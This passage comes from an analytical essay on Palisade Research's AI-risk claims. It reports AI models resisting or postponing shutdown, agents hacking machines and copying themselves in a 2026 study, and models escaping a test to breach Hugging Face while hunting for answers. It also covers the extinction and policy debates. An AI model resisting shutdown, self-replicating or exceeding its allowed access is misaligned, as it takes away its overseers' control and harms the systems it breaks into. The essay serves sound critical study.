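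The OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025), an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, similarly merged experiments from different laboratories. Its machine-written summary covered o3 and Claude Opus 4 in one sentence about models that bypassed shutdown commands and threatened engineers.

Coverage of the follow-up that autumn was uneven. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* accurately reported that clearer instructions had reduced resistance without always ending it. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* said an AI safety company had claimed chatbots might be developing a "survival drive", though its subheading also raised the possibility that the models were just prioritising tasks. Ukrainian News' *Grok is the most stubborn. AI sabotages shutdown to complete tasks* gave the correct cause in its headline. Journalists who looked for Palisade's caveat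 about the cause could therefore find it. But headlines like these made it easy to miss Palisade's other caveat, that the models of July 2025 posed no significant threat.

### From a maths quiz to catastrophe

Ladish and his colleagues see shutdown resistance as an early sign of how people might lose control of stronger systems. Thorstad accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations and that future ones probably will too. He disputes the further claim that future models would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

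His four reasons are that Palisade's task involved no significant harm, that the evidence came from one study of one task, that the problem occurred mostly in Grok 4, and that DeepMind eliminated the behaviour by explaining the request more clearly.

The strongest of these points is that the task involved no harm. Finishing a quiz against instructions doesn't show what a model would do if finishing meant killing people, since a model with any concern for human welfare would then have a strong reason to stop. The point about Grok 4 is weaker, because it relies on runs with the instruction in the user's message. With the instruction in the system prompt, o4-mini resisted in nearly a quarter of Palisade's runs. Thorstad also cites as support that models complied when told they were being shut down because a newer system was replacing them. But DeepMind had reached full compliance before adding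 that detail, so its experiment can't show that giving a reason helps.

Thorstad makes the same kind of objection to the theory. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a theorem about an agent that can make a shutdown button less likely to be pressed. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running, it will interfere with the button, because that makes the preferred outcome more likely. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent doesn't care about interfering in itself, only about what follows from it.

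Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when he tells it to. A request can change what an agent prefers, and it also carries information, since people who urgently want a machine off may know of a danger that the machine has missed. He also argues that fear of shutdown resistance can lead to remedies that make agents less useful. One proposal is to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, but such agents will pass up useful work that requires them to keep running. The dog example is a fair answer to the theorem, but it is less helpful for explaining Grok 4, which received an explicit request and still interfered with shutdown in most runs.

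### Tests on the models of 2026

Thornley also worked on the broadest recent test, published in October 2026 as *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers inserted a request to stop at various points in recordings of agents working on programming tasks, then recorded what each of seven models did next, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. This removes one innocent reason for continuing, that an attacker might have planted the request.

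With the check available, models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of trials on one set of software repairs, 3.6 percent on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 percent on recorded sessions with real developers. The researchers also ran a smaller batch without the check, and another in which they hid a false stop request in the files the agent was reading. In that last batch, the right response was to keep working. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

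| Model | Did not comply, with signature check (%) | Did not comply, without it (%) | Stopped for a false request (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 |

Fable 5's results show why the rate of disobedience alone can mislead. Without the check, the model kept working after nearly a quarter of genuine requests to stop, but it also ignored all but one of the false requests. Gemini usually stopped for both, which is a different safety problem because anyone could halt such an agent by planting a line of text in a file.

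The models' stated reasons fit a task-completion drive fairly well. In the developer sessions, about a quarter of the non-compliant responses gave priority to the task, and in others the model wrote that the work was nearly done. Kimi treated a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On the command-line tasks, the most common reason was doubt about who had sent the request.

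Models did not always comply after confirming who had sent the request to stop. In the developer sessions, 61 percent of the non-compliant responses came after a model had verified the request, though in nearly a fifth of all non-compliant responses the model had agreed to stop but chosen the label for postponing. Giving a reason did not reliably produce obedience either, as Thorstad might have hoped it would. Models nearly always stopped when they learned that someone had cancelled the task, but in the developer sessions, citing an emergency elsewhere in the company worked little better than ordering them to stop without a reason.

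Comparing Grok 4.6's 0.4 percent with Grok 4's 72 percent doesn't show that the problem has gone away, because the two tests differed. Palisade gave its agents a shutdown mechanism that they could tamper with, while Biyani and colleagues sent a request and recorded the answer. An agent that secretly prevented its operator from sending the request would pass the second test. Biyani and colleagues suggest putting the shutdown mechanism inside the agent's environment, as Palisade did, and testing models that pursue goals not given in the prompt.

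## Self-replicating agents, extinction risk and policy, 2026

An operator can shut an agent down only on machines the operator controls, so stopping an agent achieves little if it has already copied itself to someone else's computer. Palisade made self-replication its next major subject after its work on shutdown. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), published in May with Ladish as one of its six authors, reports the results. The researchers told AI agents to break into a second computer through a deliberately vulnerable website, then install and start a working copy of a model there without human help. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered questions on its new machine.

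The Qwen models, whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba has made public, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. Some models refused the task, and the table gives success rates with and without those refusals.

| Model | Working copy, excluding refusals (%) | Working copy, all runs (%) |
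|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81 | 72 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 13 | 13 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33 | 27 |

Better hacking explains little of the rise from 6 to 81 percent in under a year. Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in every run but left a working copy in only 16 percent. Opus 4.6 was much better at the tedious work after that, moving more than 100 gigabytes of files and getting unfamiliar software to run.

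Palisade quotes the rates that exclude refusals, which is the right choice for measuring capability because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. The last column, which includes refusals, better reflects how a model behaves as released, and GPT-5.4's rate is less than half as high there. Refusals are a weaker safeguard for Qwen, because anyone can train a model with public weights to stop refusing, as Ladish had shown with Llama 2.

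The researchers also let copies attack further machines. In the most striking run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a rented computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single prompt. The run shows that this kind of spread is possible. In the laboratory version, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 percent of first steps, 9 percent of second steps and 6 percent of third steps. Multiplied together, these rates imply about one complete chain in a thousand attempts.

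### Capability, and a simulation without limits

The agents copied themselves because the prompt told them to. Palisade Research wrote on X that it was testing "the agent's capability to hack and replicate, not their propensity to do so". Air and colleagues review some separate evidence on propensity. The British government's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at replication in its tests, even as models' success on replication tasks rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. Another group got Claude 3 Opus to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, but only after training it on documents that described a plan to make it comply with harmful requests. Air and colleagues accept that current systems may have no lasting motive to replicate.

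Palisade also built a simulator to estimate how far agents would spread if they replicated as well in the wild as they had in the laboratory. Each simulated model kept its measured speed and success rate, every copy made more copies, and targets never ran out. The simulated Claude Opus reached 13,000 copies in 12 hours, which Palisade called a ceiling in the same post.

Compound growth accounts for the number. If each round takes 45 minutes, within the 30 to 60 that Air and colleagues report, and 81 percent of copies produce another copy each round, sixteen rounds give about 13,000 copies. But in the experiment, the Opus agent installed Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded only 19 percent of the time. If the original agent succeeded 81 percent of the time and its copies 19 percent, sixteen rounds would yield fewer than 70. The simulation therefore assumes an endless supply of vulnerable computers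 and an Opus that can copy its own weights, neither of which the experiment had.

### How the test compares with a defended network

Outside specialists mostly accepted the result but disputed how far it applied outside the tests. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, told a newspaper that many of the test environments were "like soft jelly", a remark repeated in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He thought the outcome might look far less scary in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, described the agent's work as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. He said a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too much hardware to spread this way.

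Air and colleagues concede most of this. Their targets had no firewall or intrusion detection, and each website held login details for the machine it ran on, which real websites rarely do. The researchers also told the agent where the target was. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find a reachable, vulnerable computer with the costly chips that large models need, and they think this is probably the main bottleneck. UK AISI lists the ability to acquire money or computing power among the main things an agent would need to replicate in the wild, and Palisade's agents never had to earn money or rent computing power.

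The researchers respond that defenders are slow. Making a copy takes less than an hour, while they cite a median of 10 days for a company to notice an intruder. That figure comes from ordinary break-ins, though, and few ordinary intruders move 119 gigabytes and then run the chips at full load. Such traffic is routine at AI companies, which have the right hardware, so a copy would be hardest to spot there.

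Other researchers have now reported work similar to Palisade's. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype virus, built by researchers from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere, that uses the chips of infected computers to run the models that plan its next infection. Watkins and Palisade agree on more than the headlines suggested. He thinks criminals with AI agents are a more realistic near-term danger than a model roaming the internet, and deliberate release by people is the first of the two threats that Air and colleagues discuss. Ladish's extinction argument depends on the second, an agent that spreads on its own initiative.

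### From copies to extinction

Ladish's argument starts with training, in which companies reward models for completing difficult tasks. He told The Cognitive Revolution that when companies train models to "go hard at problems", it becomes very hard to make them respond with the nuance people want. He doesn't object to models having a drive to complete tasks, but he wants it to rank below what the developers intended and what is good for people. He takes the shutdown results as evidence that it sometimes doesn't.

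His second premise is that nobody can yet check a model's goals. Palisade Research's fundraising post said that a model might behave well because it shares human values or because it detects that it is being tested. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of a model's values when the model is more capable. The same uncertainty about motive limits what Palisade's own alarming results can prove.

Third, an agent that can copy itself is hard to stop, because each copy has to be found and disabled. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity as a last resort. They would first have to locate the agent's hardware, and backup power could then keep it running, as it did for data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events.

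The last premise is that an escaped agent would have reason to seize more computers, whatever its final goal. In a post on 25 May 2026, Ladish wrote that "compute will be food to future AI agents", because it lets them run more copies and so become smarter.

These premises lead to loss of control, but extinction requires a further step, from systems that people cannot stop to systems that kill everyone. The comparison with food suggests one route, since a species can wipe out another by taking what both need. No Palisade experiment provides evidence about that step, and it is hard to imagine an acceptable one that would. Ladish also said in the interview that there was no real threat of losing control of models as capable as those in his shutdown tests, because the developer can still switch them off at the data centre. His 9 June post about an Australian television feature mentioned "the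 risk of human extinction" but gave no probability or date.

### Whether dangerous goals are the default

Rohin Shah, who leads work on alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, takes the risk seriously enough to have made it his career. But speaking for himself to 80,000 Hours, he said he had seen no particularly compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment would happen by default. He thinks the arguments show that it could happen, but that each has significant holes when used to argue that it probably will.

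Shah's main reason is that companies will train models on tasks lasting perhaps a week or a month, not a year. Training may well teach a model to deceive people for a better score, but the natural prediction is then a model that cheats to score well by the end of the week. Taking over the world would make sense only for a model with a much longer-term goal. Shah allows that short-term cheating might generalise into long-term ambition, but he doesn't expect it to.

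He is also unpersuaded by most existing demonstrations of scheming. In the details, he tends to find a model playing the incompetent evil AI of science fiction, or one pursuing a sub-goal that a well-meaning system might also pursue. He expects researchers to see many of the underlying problems early enough to work on them. He admits one awkward exception, a model that behaves well until it is strong enough to scheme successfully.

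Ladish in effect replies that the tasks are getting longer. Part of the disagreement is therefore about something people can observe, namely how long training tasks become and whether models trained on them start to carry aims from one task to the next. Neither man puts much weight on how pleasant today's models are. Shah thinks their good conduct is weak evidence of how systems too clever for people to supervise would behave, and by the same reasoning the bad conduct of o3 or Grok 4 is weak evidence too.

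### What Ladish wants done

Palisade puts much of its effort into explaining AI risk. It has hired Petr Lebedev, a former writer and director at the science channel Veritasium, to lead its video work, and it advises Tristan Harris before his media appearances. Its audiences have included those of a festival in Sydney and Steve Bannon's *War Room*. Dave Kasten leads its full-time presence in Washington, where it had briefed dozens of policymakers by late 2025, often on other groups' research.

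At least one forecast from those briefings has held up. Ladish recalled telling congressional staff in about late 2024 that agents able to hack with little human help were coming. He based this on how quickly OpenAI's reasoning models were improving at programming.

Palisade complains that government has little capacity to test for loss of control and almost no power to limit dangerous systems, such as ones that could improve themselves with minimal human input. It wants to help draft proposals before a crisis creates demand for them. Changes to AI companies' own rules add some urgency. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic has removed autonomous replication from the capabilities that trigger its ASL-3 safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release. Both companies made these changes while the measured ability of models to replicate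 was rising.

Ladish goes further than his organisation's fundraising post. He likes several technical approaches, including controls on computing power and monitoring of models' internal workings. But according to The Cognitive Revolution's summary, the only strategy he really believes will work is an international agreement not to use recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, to set off an intelligence explosion. The agreement would last at least until people understood much better how to design and control AI's motives. It would ban only this use of AI, and Ladish actively uses current models himself.

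The proposal fits his extinction argument better than it fits the May experiment. Qwen3.6-27B is already on the internet and runs on a single chip that rents for one or two dollars an hour, so a treaty would not make it less available to criminals. Enforcement is a harder problem, because he had predicted in his earlier work on stolen weights that a state losing the race would drop its precautions. Such a state would have just as strong a reason to break a treaty, so the agreement would need some way to catch violators.

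### The summer and autumn of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that the attack involved more than 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, and that one agent had been inside the company's systems for about two and a half days beforehand.

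The incident supports Ladish's first premise better than any Palisade experiment does. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and they went to extraordinary lengths to finish a task. It also weakens the "soft jelly" objection, at least for the strongest models, because the target was a working company that had not set itself up to be hacked. OpenAI maintains in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that its product guardrails would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. That is reassuring about the products but less so about the laboratory, where the most capable models are first run.

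The incident does not change the case for the later premises. The models were trying to get an answer key, which is the kind of short-term goal that Shah predicts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* treats the case as textbook misalignment, but also cites the policy writer Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a truly rogue one, which has left its servers and is acting to evade human control. By that distinction, these models misbehaved but were not truly rogue.

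Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" as an anthropomorphism that suits headlines and hides the real issues. A week later, TMZ's *A.I. Expert Jeffrey Ladish Compares Rogue Bots to 'Jurassic Park' Raptors* (2026) gave Ladish's view of such agents. The comparison fits the problem of containment, since the film's raptors get out of enclosures that their keepers trusted, but it describes motive poorly. Raptors hunt people and want to live, whereas Ladish had spent a year explaining that models interfere with shutdown to complete a task and probably don't fear death.

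Congress was already considering legislation. One bill would require developers to publish safety cases, report serious incidents and submit to audits. Another, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to be able to shut down their systems quickly. That would help with a model on its developer's own servers, as in July, but not with a copy running on someone else's machine, the situation Palisade's May study examined.

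In September the argument about extinction reached a far larger audience than Palisade ever had. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X that accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with him. According to Fortune (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* cited his estimate alongside Geoffrey Hinton's of 10 to 20 percent, and reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as a blunder or as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing.

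Hubinger's percentage adds little to Ladish's case, because it is his judgment of much the same arguments that Shah weighed and found less worrying. His remark about the missing plan is stronger evidence, because he is in a position to know and his employer had little to gain from the admission. It bears directly on Ladish's second premise, but it doesn't show that a model with dangerous goals is likely to arise.

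### Raising money on X

Ladish also uses his account to ask for donations. On 17 March 2026 he wrote that Palisade was "quite funding constrained" and had two weeks left to claim $900,000 in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risk. On 27 April he thanked donors for giving more than that. A few months earlier, Palisade had reported having about seven months of funding.

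An organisation in that position does better when its results alarm people, which lends some weight to 1a3orn's charge that it seeks headlines. Palisade publishes its prompts, code and transcripts, so the incentive is more likely to affect which experiments it runs and how it announces them than to corrupt the data. On its own account, two alarming posts drew far more views than the replies that qualified them. By June 2026 the post announcing that agents had "learned how to self-replicate" had 682,000 views, and the reply explaining that the test measured capability had 3,100. In February, the post about the robot dog that resisted shutdown got 1.4 million views, and the reply reporting that an explicit instruction cut resistance to 2 in 100 simulated trials got 12,000. Palisade would probably lose some of the attention that helps it raise money if it moved such qualifications into the first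 post.
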